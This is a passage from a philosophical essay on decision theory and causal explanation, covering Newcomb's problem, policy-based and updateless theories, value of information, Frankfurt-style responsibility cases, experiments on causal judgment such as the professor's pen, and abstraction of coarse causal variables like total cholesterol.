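The predictor doesn't need to be nearly this good, because the evidential theory favours one box as soon as his accuracy exceeds 50.05 per cent. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) therefore argues that someone could build a real Newcomb problem with present technology, by exploiting statistical patterns in how people choose. He thinks it would be rational to take both boxes in such a case. Near-perfect accuracy, he argues, would require the predictor to simulate the participant's thoughts. If the simulation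 would also be conscious, the person deciding could not tell whether she was the participant or the simulation. If she were the simulation, her choice would determine what went into the box, so Neal concludes that causal decision theory recommends taking one box in this case. The same theory gives different advice in the two cases because in the second her choice may come before the predictor fills the box.

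Everitt and his co-authors describe a contract with a similar effect. For $300,000, the agent can bind herself to pay $2,000 if she takes both boxes. The penalty would make taking one box better by $1,000, and the predictor would expect her to respond by taking one. A causal decision theorist would therefore sign the contract before the prediction, when it could get her the million, but not afterwards. An evidential decision theorist would never sign it, since she intends to take one box anyway.

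### Seeing the money first

In the original problem, the agent observes nothing that could distinguish one situation from another, so a policy is simply a choice made early. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, also discuss a version in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the second box if and only if he expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. She now has four policies. With a 99 per cent accurate predictor, they have these average payoffs:

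| If she sees the million | If she sees an empty box | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | Takes both | $990,010 |
| Takes one box | Takes one box | $990,000 |
| Takes both | Takes both | $11,000 |
| Takes both | Takes one box | $10,010 |

Once she has looked, taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more whatever she sees. Even evidential decision theory recommends it, because she can no longer learn anything about the contents from her choice. But the policy of always taking both boxes pays only $11,000 on average, because an agent who follows it almost never sees the million.

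Here, unlike with the thermostat, we can't evaluate the actions separately for each observation and then add up the results. The formula for outcomes under a policy used P(s), the probability of each observation, which we assumed was the same for every policy. But the probability of seeing a full box is 99 per cent under two of the policies and 1 per cent under the others. We would have to write P(s; π) instead, and comparing actions after a given observation ignores how this probability differs between policies.

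An agent who could bind herself in advance would choose the first policy. MacDermott and his co-authors point out that she can do equally well without a contract if she acts as she would have bound herself to act. When critics say that causal decision theory makes people poor, its defenders usually reply that a rational agent can't help it if someone rewards irrationality. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, reports that he accepted this reply for decades before it began to sound self-pitying to him. The reply is more convincing when the agent is looking at a million dollars that nobody can take away than when she is deciding what kind of chooser to be.

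### Graphs with a node for the policy

MacDermott and his co-authors represent both choices in one graph. They give each ordinary variable an extra parent that stands for its *mechanism*, the rule that sets its probabilities. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's policy. In Newcomb's problem, two paths lead from the policy to the payoff:

policy → decision → payoff
policy → predictor's rule → prediction → payoff

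With U for the payoff, D for the decision and D̃ for the policy, the three theories calculate different expectations from this graph:

- Evidential decision theory calculates E[U | D = d, observations]. Her decision is evidence about her policy, and therefore about the prediction.
- Causal decision theory calculates E[U | do(D = d), observations]. The intervention removes the arrow from the policy to the decision, so the decision is no longer evidence about the prediction.
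- The policy-based theory calculates E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]. Changing the policy changes both the decision and the prediction.

The third expectation also leaves out the observations, which is essential when the boxes are transparent. An agent who chose a policy but treated the million in front of her as given would still take both boxes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore prefer to call theories that use the third expectation *updateless*, meaning that the agent does not update on what she has seen before choosing.

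The graph also shows why the predictor has to respond to the policy and not to the action. Suppose he tried to predict only whether she would take one box, and her rule was to take one box if and only if the million was missing. If he predicted one box, he would fill the second box and she would take both. If he predicted both, he would leave it empty and she would take one. He would always be wrong, however accurate he was supposed to be. In the graph, the prediction and the decision would each affect the other, which makes a circle. There is no circle if he predicts what she would do on seeing the million, because that is a fact about her policy.

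Policies also have causes. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) gives each decision in a game the same kind of extra parent and adds arrows into that parent from other mechanisms, because players consider the game and one another's rules when choosing their own.

### Two ways to plan with evidence

MacDermott and his co-authors' policy-based theory does not contradict the earlier theorem that intervening on a policy is no different from intervening on the next action, because the two works mean different things by intervening on a policy. In the theorem, the intervention sets each of the agent's future actions to what the policy prescribes, and a predictor who has already examined her is unaffected. In the policy-based theory's graph, it changes the rule that the predictor examines.

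In evidential decision theory, the choice between actions and policies matters even without a predictor. Everitt and colleagues show that the theory splits into two versions when an agent has to plan several steps ahead. After a history h, an *action-evidential* agent considering action a uses the probability P(e | h, a) for her next observation e. A *policy-evidential* agent also treats the rest of her plan as evidence and uses P(e | h, a, π), where π is the policy she will follow from the next step on.

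One example is a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. Petting a kitten is pleasant and does not cause infection, but infected people are more likely to do it. An agent may meet a kitten later, and she can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. Both kinds of evidential agent would refuse to pet the kitten, because petting it would be evidence of infection. The policy-evidential agent treats her plan to refuse as evidence that she is probably healthy, so she skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent doesn't get that evidence until she meets a kitten, so she pays for the test.

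Neither plan affects the parasite. The policy-evidential agent reassures herself by making a decision about a kitten she may never meet, which is a good reason to be wary of treating policies as evidence. A policy-based theory that uses interventions avoids this mistake, provided the parasite does not respond to her policy.

### A robot that reads its own program

The same difficulty can arise without a predictor. Suppose a robot reads its own program, A, and then turns left. Later it asks what would have happened if it had turned right. A is deterministic, so given what the robot observed, it must produce "left". A world in which A produces "right" from the same observations contains a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction.

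*Counterfactual nonrealism* is the view that there is no fact about what would have happened. While a robot is uncertain what it will do, it can reason with conditionals such as "if I turn right, I will get $5". On this view, that conditional is false only if the robot turns right and does not get $5. Once the robot has turned left, every conditional about turning right is true, including "if I turn right, the moon will explode". These conditionals can guide the robot only while it is uncertain, and someone who knows what the robot does can't use them to judge whether it chose well. They can also mislead the robot before it acts. If it becomes certain that it will turn left, it can infer that turning right would lead to disaster, and turn left for that reason even if turning right is better.

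Another view, *policy-dependent source code*, keeps the facts about what would have happened but lets the program vary. Program A implements the policy of turning left on reading A. A robot whose policy is to turn right on reading A must therefore have a different program, B, and would have read B instead. As with the transparent boxes, what the robot observes depends on its whole policy, including what it would do after the observation. This view requires us to give up the usual assumption that what an agent observes depends only on its earlier actions.

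If the program had been different, the programmers would have had to write something else, so something about them would have been different too. We can trace that difference back to a different random event, different initial conditions or different laws, which are much the same alternatives as in the two-bit universe.

Critics object that the view does not determine which program the robot would have had. B might be a program that always turns right, a copy of A with one exception, or a program written by people who wanted something else entirely. Which program we choose as B can affect the robot's decision. Suppose that turning left has always paid $10 and turning right $5. A robot that would turn right despite this history may be more likely to exist in a world where turning right now pays $100. If our robot imagines itself in that world, it will turn right for a bad reason.

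Defenders reply that in most problems every program with the same policy leads to the same result. They also think it stranger to imagine a program built to maximise its payoff turning right when left has the higher payoff. But they accept that the choice of program remains a theoretical problem. One solution is to change A as little as possible, so that it produces "right" in this one situation and is otherwise the same. This is a sensible convention, like leaving the first bit alone in the two-bit universe, but it doesn't come from the robot's available set, which lists what the robot could have done and not what else would have been different.

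### One structure, two variables

The two answers about Newcomb's box seem to support the definitional claim, since the box's content responds to one available set but not the other. On the opposing view, the two sets concern different variables in the same causal structure. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, puts both an agent's act and the decision theory she follows into a single causal model. He evaluates a decision theory by asking what would happen if someone made a whole population follow it, for example through education. In such a model of Newcomb's problem, there is an arrow from the agent's decision theory to the prediction, but no arrow from her act to the prediction.

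Both sides of the debate about Newcomb's problem can agree that the act has no influence on the prediction. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) proposes an alternative to causal decision theory, but it also uses a graph without that influence. The paper points out that the causal argument for taking both boxes uses the graph only to establish this independence.

*Interventionist decision theory* offers another way to keep a single structure. Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour suggested in 1994 that evidential and causal decision theorists could use the same formula for expected payoffs, and that they disagree only about whether to treat an act as an intervention. *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, a blog post, raises problems with this suggestion. An intervention in the technical sense requires an influence on the act that is independent of the act's other causes. A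 robot whose program completely determines its choice has no such influence but still has a decision to make. In other cases the influence exists but the agent can't control it, as with random electrical fluctuations in her muscles.

The third problem arises when the agent doesn't know which causal model is correct. Suppose she considers two models equally likely. In one, an intervention and an outcome each have a 90 per cent chance of occurring, and in the other each has a 10 per cent chance. The outcome doesn't depend on the intervention in either model. But if she supposes that the intervention occurs, the first model becomes more likely, and her probability for the outcome rises from 50 to 82 per cent. If she chose the intervention for this reason, she would be acting on a spurious correlation.

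The post's solution is close to the causal decision theory of Lewis and Brian Skyrms. The agent lists the causal hypotheses that her choice does not affect, compares her options under each one, and averages the results, weighted by how likely she thinks each hypothesis is. In Newcomb's problem, the hypotheses are that the box is full and that it is empty. Taking both boxes is better under each, which can be shown without mentioning interventions. These hypotheses are the two rows of the table for the agent who acts after the prediction. An agent who chooses a policy before the prediction has to use the four rows of the other table, because her choice may affect what is in the box. The recommendation therefore depends on whether she is choosing an action or a policy.

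Spohn thinks an agent facing the boxes in Newcomb's problem may have chosen already. On his account, her decision is a common cause of the prediction and of her act, so a causal decision theorist should take one box and need not suppose that anything influences the past. He compares the problem with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist will pay you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow that will make you ill for a few hours. You don't have to drink it to get the money, and by noon you will have no reason to. Spohn argues that a person who has really decided by midnight has also decided not to reconsider, so she collects the money and then drinks the toxin.

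In Newcomb's problem, however, the agent may hear about the boxes only after the predictor has filled them. Spohn suggests that by deliberating she discovers what she was committed to all along, and he admits that this may be the weak part of his account. Neal objects that people can reconsider a view they have long held and reach a different conclusion. His objection seems right for ordinary people, who change their minds about much simpler things. But he and Spohn disagree about when a person makes up her mind, not about whether a decision could influence a prediction made after it.

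The opposing view is therefore the better one for Newcomb's problem. The agent's policy influences what is in the box, but her act after the prediction does not. Both statements are true even for a bystander with no choice to make. "Her choice causes the million to be there" lacks a definite truth value only because "her choice" could refer to her policy or her act, as "gender" could refer to anatomy or chromosomes. The example does support the modelling claim, because an agent who can still choose her policy needs a model that includes it.

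The variable is harder to identify when two robots run the same program. Suppose they play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. MacDermott and his co-authors distinguish two ways of changing one robot's policy. We could change what the program does in that robot alone, which would leave the other robot as it was. Or we could suppose the program does something different wherever it runs, which would change both robots.

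An engineer could make the first change by altering one machine. She could also rewrite the program in both machines, but functional decision theory requires that this same program have a different output, which is the contradiction the robot faced when reading its own program. MacDermott and his co-authors acknowledge that nobody can yet say how to learn the effects of such a change from observation or experiment. So proponents of the opposing view can't yet say what one robot's policy causes the other to do, because nobody has explained what it would mean for the variable to have a different value.

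## Whether a causal explanation informs an agent who had no alternative

The explanatory claim is that only an agent who could have acted otherwise learns anything from a causal explanation. It implies that the technician with the sealed circuit learns nothing from hearing that the voltage causes the current. That sounds wrong in the usual sense of "learns", since she didn't know this before. The claim sounds more plausible if "learns" means getting information that helps her decide something, and decision theorists have a standard way to measure that help.

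### What it is worth to know the cause

Suppose a woman expects to fall ill this week, and that illness would be a loss of 10 for her. There is an even chance that her well water is the cause, in which case boiling it would keep her healthy at a loss of only 1. Otherwise the cause is something else, and she will fall ill whether or not she boils the water. Her average loss is 6 if she always boils it, because she loses 1 by boiling and still has a half chance of losing 10, compared with 10 if she never does.

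If someone tells her the cause before she has to choose, she can make her action depend on it, so she has four policies instead of two.

| Policy | Cost if the water is the cause | Cost if it isn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always boil | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| Never boil | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Boil only on hearing that the water is the cause | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Boil only on hearing that it isn't | 10 | 11 | 10.5 |

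The answer lowers her cost from 6 to 5.5, so it is worth 0.5 to her. In general, the *value of information* is the expected utility of choosing after learning the answer, minus the best expected utility without it:

V = Σₕ P(h) maxₐ U(a, h) − maxₐ Σₕ P(h) U(a, h)

Here *h* is a hypothesis about the cause, *a* is something she can do, and *U* is utility, which in this example is the negative of the cost. So *V* = −5.5 − (−6) = 0.5.

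She would have boiled the water anyway, so the answer helps her only if the water is harmless, by saving her the trouble. If she had thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the water was the cause, boiling and not boiling would each have had an expected loss of 10, and the answer would have been worth 0.9. In this example, that is the most the answer can be worth, and it is worth that much when she has no reason to prefer either action.

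Suppose she has no fuel. She will lose 10 under either hypothesis, so both terms of the formula are −10 and V is 0. V is also 0 for anyone else with only one option, because both maxima are taken over that option alone. The explanatory claim is most convincing in such cases.

Even when an agent has an alternative, knowing the cause is worth nothing to her if one policy is best under every hypothesis. If she boils all her water for tea anyway, boiling costs her nothing extra and is at least as good as not boiling under both hypotheses. If fuel is so expensive that boiling costs 12, not boiling is better under both.

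The formula also contains nothing specific to causes. Someone with only one option gains as little from a weather forecast as from a causal explanation. And V measures how useful information is to her, not how much she learns. Learning which of two equally likely answers is correct removes one bit of uncertainty, however many options she has.

The formula assumes that each hypothesis has the same probability whatever the agent does and whether or not she learns the answer. This assumption can fail when the agent faces a predictor. In the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, for example, her chance of seeing the million depends on her policy.

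### Decisions about something else

The woman without fuel may have other things to decide, such as whether to hire help for the harvest. If the illness lasts a day when it comes from the water and a week when it doesn't, she would like to know the cause, although she can do nothing about the illness itself.

A defender of the explanatory claim can answer that the agent is using the cause only as a sign of how long she will be in bed. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, illustrate the difference between a sign and a cause with the correlation between being beaten as a child and becoming a violent adult. The correlation is enough to predict which children are more likely to become violent, but to know whether stopping the beatings would prevent the violence, one has to know whether the beatings cause it. So the defender could restrict the claim to what an agent gains from knowing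 that something is a cause, beyond knowing that it is a reliable sign.

Even this restricted claim seems false. Suppose a landslide is about to bury the well, and everyone will have to drink from a clean spring. If the well water caused the illness, the woman will stay healthy. Otherwise she will fall ill as before. She can't learn which from the village's records, because until now everyone has drunk from the well. Hiring help costs 2, and she would lose a further 5 if she fell ill without it. If she doesn't know the cause, her best policy is to hire help. If she does know, she hires help only if she is going to fall ill, which costs 1 on average. The explanation is therefore worth 1 to her, twice what it was worth to the woman who could boil her water.

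She has no influence on the well, the landslide or her health. She needs the causal explanation because something else is going to change the water, and past correlations don't show what will happen then. That change is an intervention in Woodward's sense, which doesn't require an agent. She does need some decision to make in order to benefit from the explanation, but that is true of any information.

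### This rather than that

Philosophers including Bas van Fraassen, Peter Lipton, Christopher Hitchcock and Jonathan Schaffer have developed contrastive accounts, on which to explain is to say why one thing happened rather than another. If explanations always involve a contrast, the explanatory claim might be true for a different reason. The contrast may have to be something the agent could have brought about.

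We can contrast the woman's illness with several things. We might ask why she fell ill when her brother, who drinks the same water, did not. The water can't explain that, but a difference in immunity might. We might ask why she fell ill this week rather than last, and the answer might be that last week she was visiting her aunt and drank from another well. Or we might ask why she has a fever instead of only a headache, and the answer may depend on how much she drank.

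Contrasts also matter for the cause. If half a litre of the water is enough to make her ill, then drinking a litre rather than none caused the illness, but drinking a litre rather than half a litre didn't. "Drinking a litre made her ill" leaves out which comparison the speaker has in mind. A contrast specifies that comparison, which is part of what the set of decisions does in Heckerman and Shachter's account.

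The contrast doesn't have to come from anyone's abilities, though. Her brother's good health is a fact and was never one of her options. She can compare herself with him even if she has been tied to a bed and given well water all her life. The person who asks the question chooses the contrast, and can choose one that nobody could have brought about.

Hitchcock and Knobe's example of a student who has failed a test shows why people prefer to consider alternatives within their reach. She would not have failed if a lion had eaten the teacher, if the earth's gravity had suddenly weakened, or if she had drunk less the night before. All three statements may be true, but only the last suggests anything she could usefully do. She can still recognise that the first two are true, even though she could not bring about the conditions they describe.

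### Stars, and lessons learned too late

An astronomer can explain a supernova by contrasting the star with the sun, even though she had no influence over the explosion. The star collapsed and exploded, while the sun will not, because the star was much more massive. Nobody could have removed the extra mass, and the explosion may have happened thousands of years before its light reached her telescope. Hitchcock and Knobe point out that causal relationships can exist in astrophysics where human intervention is impossible even in principle. On their view, people value causal knowledge because it usually helps them achieve things, but the definition of a cause doesn't mention agents.

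The explanation might still help her decide where to point the telescope next. But that is a decision about observing, and she would understand the explosion just as well if she were retiring the next day. Anyone who says she has learned nothing must be using "informs" to mean "is useful to". In that case the supernova is no longer a counterexample, because the claim is no longer about explanation.

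Explanations of one's own past are more interesting, because the claim is about whether the agent *could have acted* otherwise, while the value of information depends on what she can still do. Suppose the woman had plenty of fuel yesterday, drank the water unboiled and is leaving the village for good. The explanation of her illness is of no use to her, even though she could have acted otherwise. Her neighbour had no fuel yesterday, so he could not have acted otherwise, but he will have some tomorrow and can use the explanation then.

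How much he gains from the explanation depends on what he would find out without it. Suppose the cause is the same every day, each hypothesis is equally likely, and he will have fuel from tomorrow on. Without an explanation, he boils the water tomorrow, which costs 6 on average. If he stays healthy, he learns that the water was the cause, and if he falls ill, he learns that it wasn't. From the second day his average cost is 5.5, the same as if someone had told him at the start. The explanation is therefore worth 0.5 in total, however long he stays in the village. It would be worth 0.5 a day only if he could never learn from the results.

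A defender can accommodate the neighbour by widening the available set to include later decisions, which is reasonable because a policy covers those too. "Boil the water if it made you ill before" is a policy whose usefulness depends on the explanation of yesterday's illness. The defender can also include other people. The woman who is leaving can tell her cousin about the well, and a doctor who can't save one patient may save the next.

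These additions improve the claim but also weaken it, and enough of them would leave it with no content. If the set may include an imaginary being who can take mass away from stars, even the supernova has an explanation that someone could use. Bets have the same effect without any imaginary powers. Suppose a friend offers the woman without fuel a dollar for correctly guessing whether the water was the cause. She expects 50 cents if she has to guess and a dollar if she knows, so the explanation is now worth 50 cents to her. Anyone could make such an offer about any question whose answer someone can check, such as how many windows a building has.

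To avoid this, the defender has to specify in advance whose decisions count, how far into the future, and what is at stake in them. Otherwise the claim is only that an explanation is useful to somebody if somebody has a use for it. With those limits, the claim can be false. For example, someone who counts only the villagers' decisions about water over the next year has to accept that the explanation has no value if the landslide buries the well tonight.

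### Holding someone responsible

People also want explanations so that they can decide whom to blame, a decision they make now about something in the past. *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible* (Phillips and Cushman, 2017) lists predicting others' actions and assigning responsibility for past events among the functions of thinking about alternatives. A judge who learns which of two suspects poisoned a guest can use that information to decide whom to blame, even though neither she nor the guest can change what happened. In such a case, the explanation has to be useful to the judge, but the alternatives people argue about are usually those the suspect had.

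"I had no choice" is a common excuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) connects this excuse with the principle that people are morally responsible for an act only if they had an alternative. Frankfurt's *Alternate possibilities and moral responsibility* (1969) challenges this principle with cases in which something rules out every alternative but plays no part in bringing about the act.

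*Frankfurt-Style Cases and the Significance of the First Impression* (2009) retells the best-known case. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal this. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind, and will intervene only if Jones is clearly going to decide on something else. Jones decides by himself to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. It seems unreasonable to excuse Jones just because Black was ready to intervene.

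Suppose the action is to poison a drink. Let J be 1 if Jones decides to do it by himself, B be 1 if Black steps in, and D be 1 if the guest dies:

B = 1 − J
D = J or B

The death occurs (D = 1) whatever Jones decides (J). By Heckerman and Shachter's definition, it is therefore unresponsive to his decision and has no cause with respect to it, just as nothing has a cause when only one action is available. Yet Jones's decision to poison the drink explains the death, and Black did not step in.

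Hitchcock and Knobe discuss a case with almost the same structure, but without the question of freedom. An assassin poisons a victim's drink while a backup stands ready to do it if he fails. The death doesn't depend on the assassin's action, but he causes it and the backup doesn't. They describe a promising group of theories on which we compare the actual case with a more normal one without the backup. There, the victim would have survived if the assassin had done nothing.

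The same comparison works for Jones. Without Black, the guest would have lived if Jones had decided against the poison. Jones had no power to remove Black, so his act explains the death by contrast with a situation he could not have brought about. I think this case does the most damage to the explanatory claim, because the explanation is true and a court needs it to decide whether to convict Jones or Black.

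*Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* sets out one reply, that Jones did have an alternative. Black has to detect some sign of what Jones will decide, such as a moment of hesitation, and Jones could have given a different sign. Philosophers call this the "flicker of freedom" response. It may rescue the moral principle, but it does little for the explanatory claim, because if Jones had hesitated, Black would have stepped in and the guest would still have died. Jones's options do differ in whether he poisons the guest of his own accord, and someone interested in blame may reasonably care more about that than about the death.

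Ordinary people don't seem to think moral responsibility requires open alternatives either. De Brigard's *Responsibility and the relevance of alternative future possibilities* describes experiments that cast doubt on the claim that people see moral responsibility as incompatible with determinism.

### Intending what would have happened anyway

The formal definition of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) has a similar difficulty with Jones. It compares the policy an agent follows with a reference set of policies the agent could have followed instead. Roughly, the agent intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under one of the other policies would make that policy at least as good as the one the agent follows.

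In their first example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. Suppose the insurance pays 10 and the garage is worth 3. Burning it brings him 7, and leaving it alone brings him 0. If he were certain to receive the payment anyway, leaving the garage alone would bring him 10 and he wouldn't burn it, so he intends to get the payment. If Alice's car were certain to burn anyway, leaving the garage alone would still bring him 0 and he would still burn it, so he didn't intend the loss of the car, though he foresaw it.

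The full definition allows an agent to have several reasons at once. A donor may need both the tax deduction and her friends' admiration before she is willing to give, so making the other policy as good may require guaranteeing a group of outcomes. The group must be as small as possible, which excludes side effects such as the charity's newsletter.

If the reference set contains only the agent's own policy, this requirement implies that the agent intends nothing. The policy is already as good as itself without guaranteeing any outcome, so the smallest group is empty. Ward and colleagues prove a related result, that an agent does not intentionally cause an outcome that would be the same under every policy.

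The definition uses the agent's own beliefs, so what it implies about Jones depends on what he knows. If he has never heard of Black, he thinks the guest will live unless he acts, and he can intend the death. If Jones knows that Black will make him do it, he thinks the guest will die whatever he decides, so by the definition he doesn't intentionally cause the death, even if he hates the guest and enjoys poisoning the drink. A defender could say that Jones intends only to do it willingly, but most people would probably say that he intends the death as well.

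Ward and his co-authors developed the definition for AI systems, whose beliefs are hard to examine, so they also give a version that relies only on behaviour. An experimenter guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system then acts differently. When a user asked the language model GPT-4 whether to chew aspirin for a suspected heart attack, it told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 had intended to bring about the ambulance's arrival.

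### The professor's pen

Experiments on how people select causes show which alternatives they consider when they have no decision of their own to make. *Causal judgment and moral judgment* (Knobe and Fraser, 2008) presents the most influential one, in which a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are not allowed to, but both usually do. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs to write down an important message.

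On a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave an average rating of 5.2 to the statement that the professor caused the problem and 2.8 to the statement that the assistant did. According to Hitchcock and Knobe, each participant rated only one of the statements. Either person could have prevented the problem by leaving a pen behind, so the problem depended on both actions in the same way.

Hitchcock and Knobe argue that people use "cause" to pick out suitable targets for intervention. The receptionist could solve her problem by stopping either the professor or the assistant, but it seems more fitting to make the professor follow the rule. If she already knows that either change would have worked, "the professor caused it" gives her no new information about what would have happened, so by the measure of the boiled water it is worth nothing to her. It is more like advice about which of two equally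 effective things to do.

In *Unifying morality's influence on non-moral judgments*, Phillips, Luguri and Knobe (2015) tested whether people make these judgments because a wrong act makes its alternatives seem more relevant. They recruited 400 people, and half of them read a version in which professors were allowed to take pens.

| | Taking the pen was forbidden | Taking the pen was allowed |
|---|---|---|
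| Professor caused the problem | 4.82 | 2.39 |
| Relevant to consider that he might not have taken it | 5.08 | 3.42 |

The pattern fits their explanation, but they found that it also fits the reverse, in which people first decide that the professor was the cause and then find his alternatives relevant. They therefore ran a second study with 234 people, who all read the version in which he was allowed to take the pen. Some wrote about what else he could have decided, and others summarised the story. The first group rated him as more of a cause (3.04 against 2.34), but the difference is small and both averages are on the disagreement side of the scale. They also report 322 degrees of freedom for this comparison, which is impossible with 234 people, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong.

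Another pair of their studies is about having no alternative. A captain has to lighten his ship in a storm. People mostly agreed that he was forced to act as he did when he threw his wife's cargo overboard (5.56), but mostly disagreed when he threw his wife overboard (2.54). The storm and the weight of the ship were the same in both cases, so people's opinion of whether he had an alternative depended partly on how bad the act was. Anyone who infers an agent's available set from ordinary talk about what people "had to" do will therefore include some moral judgments in it.

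Sytsma (2023), in *Resituating the Relevance of Alternatives for Attributions*, questioned the second pen study. He suggested that writing about what the professor could have done may have made people think worse of him and so call him a cause. Sytsma compared the two explanations using the same method, and the results supported his.

Sytsma, Livengood and Rose (2012), in *Two types of typicality*, hold that "cause" means something like "is responsible for" when people apply it to a person. Among 151 participants, whether professors or assistants in general took pens made no significant difference to causal ratings. But in a study with 216 participants, when the particular professor rarely took pens and the particular assistant habitually did, people rated the assistant as more of a cause, although only the professor had broken a rule. The effect of personal habits appeared again in a study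 with 760 people. Sytsma and his co-authors take this as support for their view, since a habit makes a bad result more likely sooner or later. It also fits Hitchcock and Knobe's idea of a target for intervention, because breaking a habit would prevent more shortages than preventing a single lapse.

The word "cause" itself also affects people's judgments. In *Cause, 'Cause', and Norm*, Schwenkler and Sievers rewrote the story to describe both people only as going to look for a pen. Among participants who passed a comprehension check, agreement that the professor "caused the problem" was again higher when he wasn't allowed to take pens (5.32 against 3.70). But whether he was allowed to made no significant difference to agreement that he "took a pen" (5.82 against 5.97), although taking something is also a way of causing something to happen. Schwenkler and Sievers admit that the two statements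 aren't perfectly comparable, because only the problem depended on what both people did.

The results hardest to explain in terms of alternatives come from Güver and Kneer (2025). *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias* describes a festival where a cloud of coloured powder catches fire from Mark's cigarette and injures several people. In one version, the organisers had asked everyone to wear a green cap to break a world record, and Mark didn't wear his. Participants rated him as more of a cause in this version than in one with no rule, although wearing the cap would not have prevented the fire. The difference disappeared when another group saw the two versions side by side, but it remained when the rule Mark broke was a ban on smoking.

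Güver and Kneer conclude that people want to blame someone who breaks rules, and exaggerate his part in the harm to justify the blame. Their result is a problem for the idea that people call Mark a cause because they imagine him obeying the rule, since obeying it would have changed nothing. But when participants could compare the cases, most gave no weight to the cap and considerable weight to the smoking ban.

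None of these experiments varied what the participants could do. They all read about pens, ships and cigarettes that they could not affect, and they easily said what caused what. A direct test of the explanatory claim would be to tell some people that they can boil the water and others that they can't, and then ask how much they would pay to learn whether the water was the cause. Someone who cares only about the costs in the example should pay up to 0.5 if they can boil the water and nothing if they can't. If people who can't boil it also offered to pay, they would be paying for an explanation they could not use.

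## When a coarse variable can be a cause

"The water made her ill" is a rough explanation, because water can contain many things. Boiling kills bacteria but doesn't remove lead, so whether cleaner water would have kept her healthy depends on what the cleaning removed. Water quality is a coarse variable because many different mixtures share the same value. List used coarse descriptions to argue that people have real alternatives. But if the detailed states behind one value have different effects, setting a coarse variable to that value may have no definite effect.

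### Ten points of cholesterol

The standard example comes from Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines. Doctors once thought that total blood cholesterol was important for the risk of heart disease. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) recount in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* that researchers put patients on diets that changed the total, and that a higher total increased heart disease in some experiments and reduced it in others. The total is the sum of two kinds of cholesterol, LDL and HDL. The present consensus is that LDL raises the risk and HDL lowers it, so two diets can raise the total equally and have opposite effects.

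Some invented numbers show how large the problem is. Suppose a patient has an LDL level of 130 and an HDL level of 50, and that

risk = LDL − 2·HDL.

Her total is 180 and her risk is 30. Three treatments would each raise her total by 10.

| Treatment | LDL | HDL | Total | Risk | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises LDL only | 140 | 50 | 190 | 40 | +10 |
| Raises HDL only | 130 | 60 | 190 | 10 | −20 |
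| Diet that raises both | 138 | 52 | 190 | 34 | +4 |

Raising total cholesterol by 10 points could change the risk by almost any amount, depending on how much of the increase is HDL. If h of the 10 points are HDL, the risk changes by (10 − h) − 2h = 10 − 3h, so it stays the same if a third of the increase is HDL. A treatment that raised LDL by 20 and lowered HDL by 10 would also raise the total by 10, but it would raise the risk by 40.

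We already know both of the patient's levels and the exact equation for her risk, so more information about her wouldn't help. We need a list of the ways in which her total cholesterol could change. If the diet is the only way, and it always raises LDL by four points for each point of HDL, then every extra point of total cholesterol adds 0.4 to her risk.

We could instead average over the treatments, but the result would depend on how many people take each one. For example, if half of a group of such patients took the first treatment and half took the second, their risk would fall by 5 on average. A doctor about to prescribe one of the treatments needs to know the effect of that treatment.

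### Two routes to the same answer

Rubenstein and his co-authors state a general condition for a coarse model to agree with a detailed one. A function τ turns each detailed state into a coarse state, for example by adding LDL and HDL together and leaving the risk as it is. A second function, ω, matches each detailed intervention with a coarse one. Let P be the probabilities that the detailed model gives and Q those that the coarse model gives. The condition is that, for every intervention i in an allowed set,

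τ(P under do(i)) = Q under do(ω(i)).

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) describes two procedures that must give the same result. In the first, we intervene in the detailed model and then simplify the outcome. In the second, we simplify the intervention and then carry it out in the coarse model.

In the cholesterol example, setting the two levels to 140 and 50 and setting them to 130 and 60 both match "set the total to 190". The first route gives a risk of 40 for one treatment and 10 for the other. The second route can give only one risk for both, so no coarse model satisfies the condition if both treatments are allowed. For smaller sets of treatments, some coarse models work for this patient.

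| Allowed treatments | Coarse equation | Risk at a total of 190 |
|---|---|---|
| Those that change LDL only | risk = total − 150 | 40 |
| Those that change HDL only | risk = 390 − 2·total | 10 |
| Diets that change LDL and HDL in the ratio 4 to 1 | risk = 0.4·total − 42 | 34 |

All three equations give the correct risk of 30 for the patient's current total of 180. Each equation is correct for the treatments in its own row, but would be wrong if a treatment from another row were allowed.

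Rubenstein and his co-authors also require ω to preserve the way interventions build on one another. If someone can remove one light bulb and then a second, the matching coarse interventions should also be possible in that order, without undoing the first. Without this requirement, ω could match interventions in odd ways. If two quantities always cancel, their sum is always zero, so doing nothing in the detailed model could match an intervention that holds the sum at zero in the coarse one.

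Merging variables is harmless when the differences it hides don't affect the outcome. If HDL were exactly as harmful as LDL, every treatment that added 10 points to total cholesterol would have the same effect. Beckers and Halpern advise more generally against replacing three variables with their sum if different values with the same sum lead to different outcomes.

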